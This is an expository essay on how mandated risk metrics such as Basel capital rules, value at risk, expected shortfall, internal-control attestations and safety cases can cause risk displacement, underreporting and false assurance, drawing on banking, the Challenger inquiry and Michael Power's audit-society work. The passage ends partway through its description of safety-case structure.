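# Unintended effects of mandated risk metrics, in financial regulation and in AI regulation

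## How a risk number becomes a legal requirement

A mandated risk metric is a number or graded score that a rule requires a firm or public agency to produce, and whose value has consequences. The most detailed examples come from banking. Since the late 1980s, regulators in most large economies have required banks to express the riskiness of their loans, and later of their trades, as numbers. Those numbers determine how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners. Company law also requires a signed statement that a firm's accounting controls work. More recently, lawmakers and AI developers have begun to apply similar devices to AI systems, including risk scores, bias audits, risk thresholds and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

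Critics suspect that such requirements have unintended effects. Firms may move towards risks that the number leaves out and understate those it covers, and people who read the number may trust it too much. Bank capital rules are the clearest example of how this could happen, because their formulas are public and their consequences are precise.

### Prices, triggers and disclosures

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes, which is essentially its shareholders' stake. When borrowers default, the losses reduce this stake before they reach depositors. Capital rules set a minimum stake that rises with measured risk. Robert Weber, a legal scholar, writes in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* (2010) that the requirement both creates a buffer against losses and works as a "risk tax" on riskier lines of business. Shareholders' money usually costs a bank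 more than deposits do, so a higher risk number makes an activity more expensive to run.

Rules also set limits on risk numbers and penalise firms that cross them. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that a US bank counts as undercapitalised if its total capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The bank then cannot pay dividends, must within 45 days send its regulator a plan to restore its capital, and cannot grow until the plan is approved. If its tangible equity drops to 2% of total assets, the authorities may close it.

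The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors that writes the model rules, also requires banks to publish a standard table of their capital, their risk-weighted assets and the ratios between them, so that investors and trading partners can judge a bank's strength for themselves.

A single risk figure often has several effects at once. A bank that reports lower risk-weighted assets has lower lending costs, is further from the threshold for penalties and looks stronger to investors.

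### The capital charge on a loan

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* set the minimum for total capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, before various additional buffers. A risk weight is the percentage of an asset's value that counts in this calculation. Take a loan of €100m with a risk weight of 50%:

€100m × 50% × 8% = €4m of required capital

At a risk weight of 35%, the same loan needs only €2.8m of capital. The €4m needed at the higher weight would then support about €143m of lending instead of €100m, even if neither the borrower nor the loan changes.

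In the simplest version, regulators publish the weights in a table. Some current American weights are 0% for US government bonds, 50% for most first mortgages on homes, and 100% for most lending to companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such a table is easy to check but coarse. Under the first international agreement, the Basel Accord of 1988, an unsecured loan to a very safe company required as much capital as one to a risky company. National regulators write the Committee's standards into their own rules; the Accord itself had no legal force, and still has none in the United States.

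### How banks' own models entered the rules

The 1988 Accord dealt mainly with credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to pay. In 1993 the Committee proposed another standard table for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. By then large banks were building statistical models of their trading risk, and they asked to use those instead. McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick (2014), in *Basel III C*, explain that regulators thought a rule detached from banks' own risk management might discourage banks from improving it. In 1996 the Committee agreed to accept internal models, which are a bank's own risk models, approved by its supervisor for setting required capital. The Basel Committee (1996) reported estimates, based on the actual portfolios of several major banks, that models would generally produce a lower capital requirement than the standard method. It welcomed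 this as a reward for diversification and good modelling.

The 1996 rules centred on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A one-day VaR of €10m at the 99% level means that the portfolio should lose more than €10m on one trading day in a hundred, or two to three days a year. VaR does not measure how much more, so two portfolios can both have a VaR of €10m even if, on the days when they lose more than that, one loses €12m on average and the other €60m. Expected shortfall, the average loss when losses exceed VaR, would distinguish them, and the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* records that the trading rules have since moved to it.

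Under the 1996 formula, which the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out, a bank computes its VaR every day at the 99% level, for a ten-day period, from at least one year of past data. Its capital charge is then

the higher of (a) the previous day's VaR and (b) *m* × the average VaR of the preceding 60 business days

where the multiplier *m* starts at 3 and can rise to 4. If yesterday's VaR was €12m and the 60-day average is €10m, the charge is €30m. To combine this with the rules on loans, the bank multiplies the charge by 12.5 (the inverse of 8%) and adds the result, here €375m, to its risk-weighted assets.

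Many banks objected that a multiplier of 3 was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee replied that extreme price moves are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, that end-of-day figures leave out trading within the day, and that no model adequately captures exceptional events. The multiplier addresses these problems only loosely. Tripling a VaR figure adds capital in proportion to the risk the model measures, so a portfolio with a small VaR and a large exposure to some exceptional event still has a low capital requirement. After the heavy trading losses of the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the Basel Committee itself wrote that the 1996 framework "does not capture some key risks" and began revisions that later reforms continued.

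### Checking the model against events

A bank that supplies its own risk number has a reason to supply a low one. The main safeguard in 1996 was backtesting, which compares past risk estimates with the losses that followed. Each quarter the bank reviews the last 250 or so trading days and counts the exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its VaR. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sorts the count into coloured zones.

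| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year. In the yellow zone, the increase normally applies, but the bank can avoid it by showing that its model is sound and that the exceptions were bad luck. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic, and the supervisor may withdraw permission to use the model.

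The Committee published the test's error rates along with it. An accurate model will land outside the green zone in 10.8% of years by chance alone. More important here, the test also passes some inaccurate models. A model whose VaR covers only 97% of days, when it should cover 99%, stays in the green zone in 12.8% of years, and a model that covers 98% stays there in 43.9%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 97% model understates VaR by about a fifth. So a bank that modestly understates its VaR has a fair chance of passing in any one year, although its chance of passing every year shrinks over time.

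Two other features limit what a green result can establish. The capital charge uses ten-day VaR, but the test uses one-day VaR because a trading portfolio changes too much in ten days for a clean comparison. The test also counts a loss just above VaR the same as a loss ten times as large, and the Committee could only advise supervisors to take the size into account.

### Probability of default

Basel II, issued by the Basel Committee in 2004, extended the use of internal models to credit risk. Under its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval may use its own estimates to calculate the capital it must hold against a loan. The central estimate is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. Other estimates are the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default and the amount outstanding at that time.

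The chapter on risk-weight functions in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* gives the formula that turns these estimates into a risk weight. In outline, the formula converts the bank's estimate of the probability of default in an ordinary year into the default rate that would occur in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. It then multiplies that rate by the share lost on each default, subtracts the losses the bank should expect anyway, and increases the result for longer loans.

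Required capital for the €100m loan is sensitive to the estimated probability of default. Suppose that the borrower is a large company, that a default would cost 45% of the loan, and that the loan has the 2.5-year maturity that the Basel Committee (2019) assumes in its own illustrations. With a probability of default of 0.25%, the formula gives a risk weight of about 50% and required capital of roughly €4m. With 0.13%, the risk weight is about 35% and required capital is roughly €2.8m. Among a thousand similar loans, the higher estimate implies two or three defaults a year, and the lower implies one or two. A supervisor would need many years of data to tell which estimate was right, whereas backtesting a VaR model yields 250 observations a year.

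Regulators have since restricted the use of internal models, and a US proposal of March 2026 would keep them for market risk but reduce their use elsewhere.

### A control in place of a number

Some rules require a verdict on a firm's procedures rather than a number. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires the management of a listed company to state each year whether its controls over financial reporting are effective, and for larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. This internal-control attestation works much like a score with two values. Management cannot call the controls effective if they have even one serious flaw, known as a material weakness.

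### Three ways to go wrong

The general suspicion about such measures is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, discussed Britain's attempts to steer its economy by the statistical relation between interest rates and the money supply. The relation had looked stable until the authorities began to rely on it. Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

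The law does not specify how a measure fails. This matters for risk metrics because different failures call for different evidence and remedies. The €100m loan can illustrate each kind of failure.

Suppose the bank sells the loan and buys a riskier one with the same risk weight to earn more interest. Its reported figures are still accurate, but its actual risk has gone up. This is risk displacement, the movement of exposure from risks a metric captures to risks it does not. To show it, a researcher needs to measure the uncaptured risk separately and find that it grew more at firms under the rule than at comparable firms outside it. A before-and-after comparison is not enough. For example, the Congressional Research Service recounts that when US regulators set one flat ratio of capital to assets in the 1980s, banks began to hold higher-yielding assets and to expand business that did not appear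 on their balance sheets. Displacement would produce this pattern, but banks may have had other reasons for both changes.

Now suppose the bank keeps the loan and reports a probability of default of 0.13% when its own records point to 0.25%. This is underreporting, which means stating a captured risk as lower than the reporter's information supports. An honest mistake is not underreporting, so disagreement between banks is only weak evidence of it. McNamara and colleagues describe an exercise in which the Basel Committee gave 15 banks identical trading portfolios. For the most diversified one, the banks' models produced capital requirements from €13.4m to €34.2m. These cannot all be good estimates, but the low ones could reflect either self-interest or a different choice of data. Better evidence would be estimates that fall when a bank is short of capital, or that are below later losses year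 after year at the banks that gain most from low estimates.

A bank can also lower its reported risk through timing. The 1996 amendment told supervisors to watch for banks that pass positions to others on reporting dates, which the Basel Committee described as a way "to escape measurement". The reported figure would be correct for that day, but the bank would know that it was too low for the rest of the quarter.

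False assurance occurs when a metric gives its readers more confidence than it justifies, which can happen even when the bank has reported honestly and moved no risk elsewhere. An investor might take a healthy capital ratio as proof that the bank would survive a crisis, although the ratio reflects only the risks in its formula. Finding evidence of false assurance requires studying readers' own beliefs and decisions to see whether supervisors, directors or investors who receive the number ask fewer questions, or accept more risk, than similar people who do not. The wording of the rules may contribute to the problem. The Basel Committee's current glossary defines VaR as a measure of the "worst expected loss", which a newcomer could easily take to mean the most a bank can lose. At the 99% level, however, a bank should expect a loss larger than an accurate one-day VaR two or three times a year.

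## The argument that required metrics push risk out of sight

A trader can meet a VaR limit by taking less risk, or by taking risks whose losses are too rare to affect VaR. The theoretical argument for risk displacement is that the second option is often more profitable.

### Two books under one limit

Suppose a bank gives each of two trading books (sets of positions under one manager) a limit of $10m on its one-day 99% VaR. Book A holds ordinary securities, and its daily results follow a normal distribution. Its VaR is $10m. Its expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 1% of days, is about $11.5m, only slightly more than the limit.

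Book B sells insurance against a market crash. It earns $3m on most days and loses $500m with a probability of 0.5%, or about once in 200 trading days. Because the book makes money on 99.5% of days, its 99% VaR shows no loss at all, and it passes the limit with the whole $10m unused. Yet half of its worst 1% of days are crash days:

99% expected shortfall = (0.5 × $500m) − (0.5 × $3m) ≈ $250m

That is more than 20 times the figure for Book A.

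Backtesting would rarely catch the problem. Book B should have one or two exceptions in 250 days, so it would stay in the green zone in about 99 years out of 100, compared with 89 for Book A, which has a perfectly accurate model. In more than a quarter of years, Book B would have no losing days.

The trick works only if the loss is rarer than the threshold over the period the bank measures. The chance of at least one crash in ten days is almost 5%, so a 99% VaR calculated directly over ten days would include the $500m loss. Under that limit, a trader would need to insure against a rarer event, with a chance below about 0.1% a day.

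The example shows that a firm could hide risk from VaR, but it gives no reason to think that a limit would make a firm do so. Economists have offered several such reasons.

### Rewarding the task that can be measured

The most general reason comes from the economics of employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer whose employee has several duties, some easier to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. A factory that pays by the piece has the same difficulty if it cannot easily judge quality, or if workers neglect the machines to produce more.

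A simple version of the model has two tasks. The employee divides effort between them, giving *t*₁ to the first and *t*₂ to the second, and earns *a*₁ and *a*₂ per unit. The cost to the employee depends only on total effort, so the employee chooses the split that maximises

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

An employee who moves an hour from the second task to the first works no harder and earns *a*₁ − *a*₂ more. If the employer cannot measure the second task, *a*₂ is zero, and any positive reward for the first leads the employee to put all their effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it become harder to measure. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task. The employer can also give the two tasks to different people, or replace pay for results with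 limits on what the employee may do.

In a bank, the measurable task might be reducing VaR, and the unmeasured one might be looking for exposures that the VaR model omits. A capital charge based on VaR rewards only the first. But the two tasks do not always compete. If a bank lowers its VaR by halving all its positions, it also reduces the risks that the model omits. The multitask argument therefore applies when the tasks draw on the same limited time or money. It also requires that the capital rule constrain the bank, since a bank with far more capital than the rule requires gains little from a lower VaR.

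### Leaving the worst states uninsured

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee neglects a task because nobody pays for it. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) finds that a VaR limit can increase extreme losses even for a cautious investor who bears every loss personally.

The investor in the model trades continuously and cares about wealth at a fixed future date. Each extra dollar brings less satisfaction than the one before, so the investor dislikes risk. Under the limit, the probability of ending with less than a set amount, the floor, must not exceed a small figure such as 1%.

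To stay above the floor, the investor has to buy protection against bad outcomes. Relative to the probability of the outcome, protection is most expensive for outcomes in which the whole market has collapsed, because that is when everyone most wants cash. The limit restricts only the probability of a shortfall, not its size. Insuring against a mild slump with a probability of 1% therefore does as much to meet the limit as insuring against a catastrophe with the same probability, and it costs less. The cheapest way to comply is to insure against the moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst 1% uninsured. Investors with different preferences and wealth would all leave the same outcomes uninsured, because the choice depends only on what protection costs.

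The investor pays for this insurance by accepting less wealth in good outcomes and in the worst ones. Basak and Shapiro illustrate their formulas with a one-year horizon, a floor at 90% of starting wealth and a 1% allowed chance of ending below it. For those values, the formulas imply that an investor with no limit would end the year below the floor in about 28% of cases. The limit cuts this to 1%, but makes the investor about 11% poorer in every outcome outside the insured range. In the mildest of the uninsured losses, an investor with no limit keeps about 45% of starting wealth, and one who obeys the limit keeps about 40%.

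The limit can also encourage gambling along the way. When the market has fallen far enough that the investor might miss the floor but could still reach it, the investor holds more shares than an unrestricted investor would. A recovery would bring wealth back to the floor, while a further fall would lead to outcomes that the limit doesn't cover.

Basak and Shapiro propose instead limiting the expected loss below the floor, weighting each dollar of loss by the cost of insuring against it. A larger shortfall therefore counts more toward the limit. The investor still leaves the worst outcomes partly uninsured, but keeps more wealth in them than an unrestricted investor would and never takes a larger position in shares.

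In many of their examples, losses in the worst outcomes were only 1% to 10% larger under the VaR limit than with no limit at all. They were two to ten times larger than under this alternative, but that comparison overstates the harm of the VaR limit, because most of the difference comes from the extra protection the alternative provides.

The effect is weaker still in later models. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, allowed prices to jump suddenly. Their investor moved towards insuring against all the bad outcomes, which eased the problem that Basak and Shapiro had identified. Timing also matters. Basak and Shapiro's investor has to meet the VaR limit at one date, whereas banks calculate VaR daily. Basak and Shapiro wrote that many of their results carry over to a limit applied repeatedly. But according to Armstrong, Brigo and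 Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, a 2008 model by Cuoco, He and Isaenko showed that a VaR limit enforced throughout the trading period can reduce risk-taking in all market conditions.

Basak and Shapiro's result doesn't require investors to be dishonest or reckless, but it holds only if the limit constrains them. An investor who would have met the limit anyway doesn't need to buy insurance and changes nothing.

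### Why expected shortfall can fail too

Expected shortfall, which regulators have since adopted for trading books, would reveal the risk in Book B. But it can also fail if the person taking the risk does not bear extreme losses. A trader earns a bonus for a large profit but loses only a job and a reputation for ruining the bank, however large the loss. A bank's shareholders similarly cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

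Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, modelled a trader for whom a loss twice as large is less than twice as bad. They proved that, in many standard market models, a limit on expected shortfall does not reduce the best result this trader can achieve.

The reason is that expected shortfall is an average, so a loss can grow as long as its probability shrinks to match. Consider two more books, each of which gains $1m on ordinary days:

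| | Rare loss | Chance on a given day | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book C | $1.25bn | 1 in 10,000 | $11.5m |
| Book D | $12.5bn | 1 in 100,000 | $11.5m |

Books C and D have the same expected shortfall as the harmless Book A. Book D's rare loss is ten times worse for the bank than Book C's, but a trader who would be dismissed after either loss is safer with Book D, because dismissal is ten times less likely. The trader can keep making the potential loss larger and rarer indefinitely without exceeding the limit.

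In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), Armstrong and Brigo traced the problem to a property called positive homogeneity, which means that doubling a portfolio doubles its measured risk. A portfolio with zero measured risk therefore still has zero measured risk when it is scaled up. For example, a portfolio might gain $1m on every day but one in 10,000, when it loses $99m. The worst 1% of days include 99 ordinary days for each disaster, so the gains cancel the loss and the 99% expected shortfall is zero. A portfolio a thousand times larger would gain $1bn on most days and risk losing $99bn, and its expected shortfall would still be zero.

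The trader can enlarge a book like this only if it costs nothing to set up. In this example, that requires buyers to pay at least 100 times the expected loss for protection against the disaster. In Black-Scholes, the textbook model of option prices, some outcomes are always extreme enough for protection against them to sell at such a price. In a market with only normally distributed assets and no options, the same opportunity would require unrealistically high returns.

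Armstrong and Brigo checked which case is closer to reality using the quoted prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on five days in February 2014. Under both probability models they tried, a trader could have built a portfolio of this kind on all five days despite a 99% expected-shortfall limit. They caution that the answer depends heavily on the probability model the risk manager chooses. Their calculation also assumes that the trader can buy or sell any quantity at the quoted price, which would not be true of very large positions.

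They found that a different type of limit does work, one in which the risk manager scores each possible loss with a penalty that grows faster than the loss. A huge loss then uses up the allowance even when its probability is tiny.

Frequent checking helps against this trader as well, up to a point. Armstrong and colleagues studied a trader who can hold only cash and a risky asset, such as a share, and whose risk limit applies at every moment. That trader could reproduce the payoff of Book C or Book D only by sometimes taking an enormous position in the asset as the market was falling, which the limit forbids. VaR and expected shortfall then both work like a cap on the size of the position. The cap fails only if the asset's return is extraordinarily high for its risk. With interest rates near zero and a ten-day 99% VaR, the threshold under their formula is an annual Sharpe ratio (return above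 the safe rate, divided by volatility) of more than 11. Basak and Shapiro's illustration uses a ratio of 0.4.

The protection disappears if the trader can buy derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of another asset. A derivative can provide the whole payoff from the start, so the trader doesn't need to build up a position later. Whenever market moves bring expected shortfall close to the limit, the trader replaces the contract with a new one whose disastrous loss is again improbable enough to comply. This argument depends on limited liability, or on some other reason for the trader to disregard extreme losses. A trader whose distress grew faster than the loss would not want to hold Book D.

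### When every firm has to sell at once

Each of these models describes a single decision-maker. When many firms obey similar limits, their own trades can cause the losses they are trying to measure. Economists call this endogenous risk, in contrast to risk from outside events such as a bad harvest.

Suppose a bank has a VaR limit of $10m and holds shares with a daily volatility of 1%. With normally distributed returns, 99% VaR is about 2.33% of the value of the holding, so the bank can own about $430m of shares. If a market shock raises its estimate of volatility to 1.5%, the same limit allows only about $287m, and a bank that was at its limit has to sell a third of its shares. One bank could probably find buyers easily. But if most large banks use similar models and are close to their limits, they all have to sell at the same time, and the usual buyers are selling too. The sales push prices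 down further, which raises measured volatility and forces the banks to sell more.

A bank's value-at-risk (VaR) model typically estimates risk from past prices and treats future price changes as independent of what banks do. In *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004) compared a simulated market in which traders faced a VaR limit with the same market without one. The limit made prices lower on average and more volatile. These effects were strongest in crises, and they concluded that risk regulation might make financial instability worse.

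This displacement happens across the whole market. Each bank may have reduced the risk in its own figures, but the danger that other banks will sell at the same time has grown, and no bank's figures include it.

Other models differ on the size and even the direction of the effect. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, investors with VaR limits make prices more volatile when the market is falling and less volatile when it is rising. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extended that model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and found that risk managers tend to reduce volatility, as regulators intend, but have undesirable effects in some cases. Theory alone does not show which result applies to real markets.

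The argument that risk limits force banks to sell assumes that banks use common models, or at least that their limits tighten together. If banks measured risk in different ways, some could still buy when others had to sell.

### Does any objective rule raise risk?

*Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk* (Maymin and Maymin, 2010) makes the most sweeping claim, that any objective formula for measuring banks' risk will lead banks to take more risk than they otherwise would and to concentrate it in the same places.

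Suppose that 1,000 shares are all equally risky, and that a regulator estimates the volatility of each from five years of monthly returns. Some estimates will be too low by chance. Maymin and Maymin prove that the 1% of shares with the lowest estimates will on average appear only 76% as volatile as they are. If required capital is proportional to estimated volatility, banks will have to hold about a quarter less capital against these shares than they should. They argue that banks will therefore crowd into these shares, and will all be short of capital at the same time when the shares' volatility returns to normal.

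In data on American shares from 1932 to 2003, the 1% with the lowest volatility over five years were on average 85% more volatile over the next five. Daily data would make the volatility estimates more accurate, but in simulations, a realistic number of extreme price moves brought back much of the error.

A bank that searches for assets with low measured risk will tend to find assets whose risk the formula understates. This statistical part of the argument is convincing, but the inference that overall risk therefore increases is much weaker.

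The share data don't show what banks bought. They also show only how each group of shares changed relative to its own past. A share with very low volatility that becomes 85% more volatile may still be safer than the average share, so a bank that switched into such shares could have too little capital for its risk and still be taking less risk than before.

The argument also assumes that nobody restrains the bank. Deposit insurance means that depositors need not care what it does with their money, and limited liability means that its shareholders keep the gains from a gamble without bearing all the losses. Maymin and Maymin support the first point with American surveys in which only about 2% of households chose their bank mainly for safety. But if neither depositors nor shareholders restrain the bank, removing the capital rule alone would leave it free to gamble as much as it liked, as Maymin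 and Maymin themselves point out with the example of an insured bank that spends its deposits on lottery tickets. The alternative they compare favourably with the capital rule has no deposit insurance either, and they do not estimate how risky it would be, given the bank runs that deposit insurance exists to prevent.

They extend the claim even to a rule requiring capital equal to 100% of an asset's value, but their own reasoning does not support this. If shareholders' money pays for the whole asset, the shareholders bear any fall in its value and cannot pass the loss to depositors or anyone else.

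Finally, the crowding occurs only if all banks find the same assets attractive. This is plausible when they use a standard table of risk weights, but less so when they use their own models, which produced widely different results for identical portfolios in the Basel Committee's exercise with 15 banks.

Maymin and Maymin also discuss a 2007 study by Kaplanski and Levy, who found that some level of VaR-based regulation is optimal but that the Basel requirement exceeded it. Maymin and Maymin object that this study assumes banks know the true risk of each asset and do not exploit errors in the estimates. The objection is fair, but it shows only that such errors reduce the benefit of a rule. Whether they outweigh the benefit depends on how large the errors are, how strongly limited liability encourages banks to exploit them, and how many banks rely on a common model.

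## The argument that required numbers create false assurance

In the models of risk displacement, traders can exploit a VaR limit because they know exactly what it leaves out. Other critics worry that risk numbers give false assurance to directors, supervisors and engineers who rely on them without knowing their weaknesses.

### Taleb and Jorion on value at risk

The best-known dispute began with *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996), an interview in the magazine Derivatives Strategy. Taleb, an options trader, called VaR charlatanism. A bank must know the probabilities of rare events to calculate VaR, and Taleb had spent almost 15 years trying to forecast the volatilities and correlations behind them, often badly. He argued that VaR's false precision would lead people to hold larger positions than they would without it. He said that a pilot with a faulty altimeter will crash, while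 a pilot with no altimeter will look out of the window.

Taleb's main example was the firms that clear options trades. They used to count how many options each trader had sold and call anyone who had sold too many. By his account, after they switched to statistical measures, traders built up huge positions in options that would lose money if the market fell, and these positions helped to accelerate the crash of 1987. This is a trader's recollection, and he gives no figures. It also combines two effects. The clearing firms felt safer, and the traders took advantage of what the new measures missed. The second effect, risk displacement, could occur even if nobody believed the numbers.

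Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who had written a textbook on VaR, replied in 1997 that even a rough VaR figure could warn an institution that its bets were too large. His examples were Orange County in California, whose investment fund lost about $1.6bn in 1994, and the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, which lost heavily on derivatives in the same year. He wanted banks to use VaR alongside other methods. He had already examined the sampling error in VaR figures in *Risk2* (Jorion, 1996), and had still called the measure indispensable.

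Jorion also argued that past data give a much more precise estimate of an asset's daily volatility than of its average daily return. Suppose the average return is 0.04%, the volatility is 1%, and returns are independent and normally distributed. With 250 days of data, the standard error of the average is about 0.06%, which is larger than the average itself, while the standard error of the volatility is only about 0.045%. A VaR of $10m calculated from that volatility would therefore have a 95% margin of error of roughly $0.9m, which is precise enough for most purposes.

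Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, answered that volatility is too unstable for such a calculation. He reported that portfolios of 75 securities often moved by seven standard deviations or more, even in quiet markets. If returns were normally distributed with a known volatility, a daily loss that large would occur about once in three billion years. More data of the same kind would not correct so large an error in the model.

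Taleb was also unimpressed by the Orange County example. The fund had borrowed heavily, and anyone can see without statistics that a 10% fall wipes out an investor who has borrowed to hold ten times their own money. Instead of using VaR, he wanted risk managers to list possible crises and the loss in each, without attaching probabilities. He also predicted that bankers would use VaR as an "alibi" after a disaster, to show that they had been diligent and that the loss was unforeseeable. A legal requirement would strengthen that excuse, since the bank could add that it had used an approved method.

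Jorion and Taleb agreed on much of this, but Jorion wanted to supplement VaR, and Taleb wanted to suspend it until someone could measure rare risks properly. The altimeter comparison does not settle their disagreement, because it assumes that a pilot who has an altimeter stops looking out of the window, while Jorion's proposal assumes that the pilot keeps looking. Neither man offered evidence about what risk managers do, which researchers have since tested in experiments. Taleb's own remedy could also create false assurance, if a board that had prepared for six listed crises stopped thinking about any others.

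VaR was still largely voluntary when they argued. Jorion later wrote that banks began using their own VaR models to calculate required capital at the end of 1997. But the US had just adopted a disclosure rule. According to GlobalCapital's *VAR*, the January 1997 rule required financial firms and companies worth more than $2.5bn to report measures of their market risk. VaR was one of the measures they could choose.

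### The Space Shuttle's official odds

Taleb feared that a number would replace experienced judgement. The physicist Richard Feynman found that the two differed widely at NASA, the US space agency, when he served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

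Past rocket launches did not support such a number. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

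The Shuttle's record could not show which estimate was right, because it had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Even if the risk of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

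The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Those at the manufacturer of the Shuttle's main engines put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, and those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300. The Shuttle therefore shows only that the official figure hid a wide disagreement from anyone who relied on it, not that informal judgement is reliable.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not decide between them. The managers may have wanted to reassure the government to protect their funding, which would be underreporting. Or they may have believed the figure because they and their engineers communicated so badly, in which case they were falsely assured themselves.

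The NASA document that Feynman quoted on crewed flight was part of a safety analysis for missions carrying plutonium power units. A 1977 presidential directive required a formal safety review and White House approval for such launches, but no law set a maximum failure probability for the Shuttle.

### How organisations come to check the record

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power offered an explanation for why organisations keep relying on such reassurance, one that doesn't depend on any particular number being wrong. Auditing had grown rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power attributed this growth to political demands for accountability and control.

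An auditor of teaching, for example, cannot sit through every lesson. It is much easier to check that the university has a procedure for reviewing its courses and that its staff have kept the forms. The university knows this, so it creates procedures and records that an auditor can inspect. After a while the auditor is mainly checking the university's system for checking itself. A good report then means that the system exists and produces records, though students and ministers may still read it as a judgment of the teaching.

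Power described two ways auditing can go wrong, which he called decoupling and colonisation. In decoupling, a separate office handles the audit and the real work carries on as before, so the audit reveals little about that work. In colonisation, the audit changes the work, for example when lecturers spend their time on whatever they can document. Both can happen without anyone lying. A scandal doesn't necessarily discredit auditing either, because it is easy to blame a missing check and add a new one.

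After the financial crisis, *The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) applied the argument to enterprise risk management. In this method, a company lists the risks across all its departments, assigns controls to them and compares the total with its "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to take. Power argued that companies treated this appetite too much as a fixed quantity, when it emerges from continuing arguments inside the organisation about values as well as metrics. He also thought that a "logic of the audit trail" governed the method, so that managers recorded risks that fitted within the company's boundaries and had a control and an owner. The danger in 2008 came largely from connections between firms, which no single firm's list of risks could show.

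Power concluded that this method provides security only in some circumstances at best, and that the security is illusory at worst. He saw business continuity management, in which a firm plans how to keep operating after a disruption, as a possible model for reform. The firm has to consider suppliers, electricity companies and anyone else whose failure would stop its work.

Power's argument concerns demands for proof in general, and he did not isolate the effect of a legal mandate. Regulators and rating agencies encouraged enterprise risk management, but most companies had no legal duty to adopt it. Audits of company accounts are often compulsory, and many of the public-sector audits he described were conditions of government funding.

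The evidence for the argument also has weaknesses. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three that critics had raised: his focus on Britain, his tendency to choose cases in which auditing had already had the effects he described, and the lack of a theory of how those effects persist. The second is the most serious here, because someone who studies only failed audits cannot tell how often audits find real problems, or whether organisations without them do worse. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) supplied the missing theory and concluded, more mildly than his early work might suggest, that auditing does not inherently undermine what it checks and may add value.

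### How a safety case works

Engineers in dangerous industries have to persuade others that a system is safe before anyone knows whether it will fail. In Britain they often do this with a safety case. The nuclear industry has had to produce safety cases since 1965, and the offshore oil industry since 1992, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the disaster, wanted operators to work out for themselves why their platforms were safe, instead of merely following detailed rules.

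The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes the usual structure. At the top is a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its authors divide this into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test or maintenance records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For a compartment of an aircraft that contains both fuel pipes and a hot duct, part of the structure might be:

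| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel will rarely enter the compartment | The pipe joints seldom leak | Records of past leaks |
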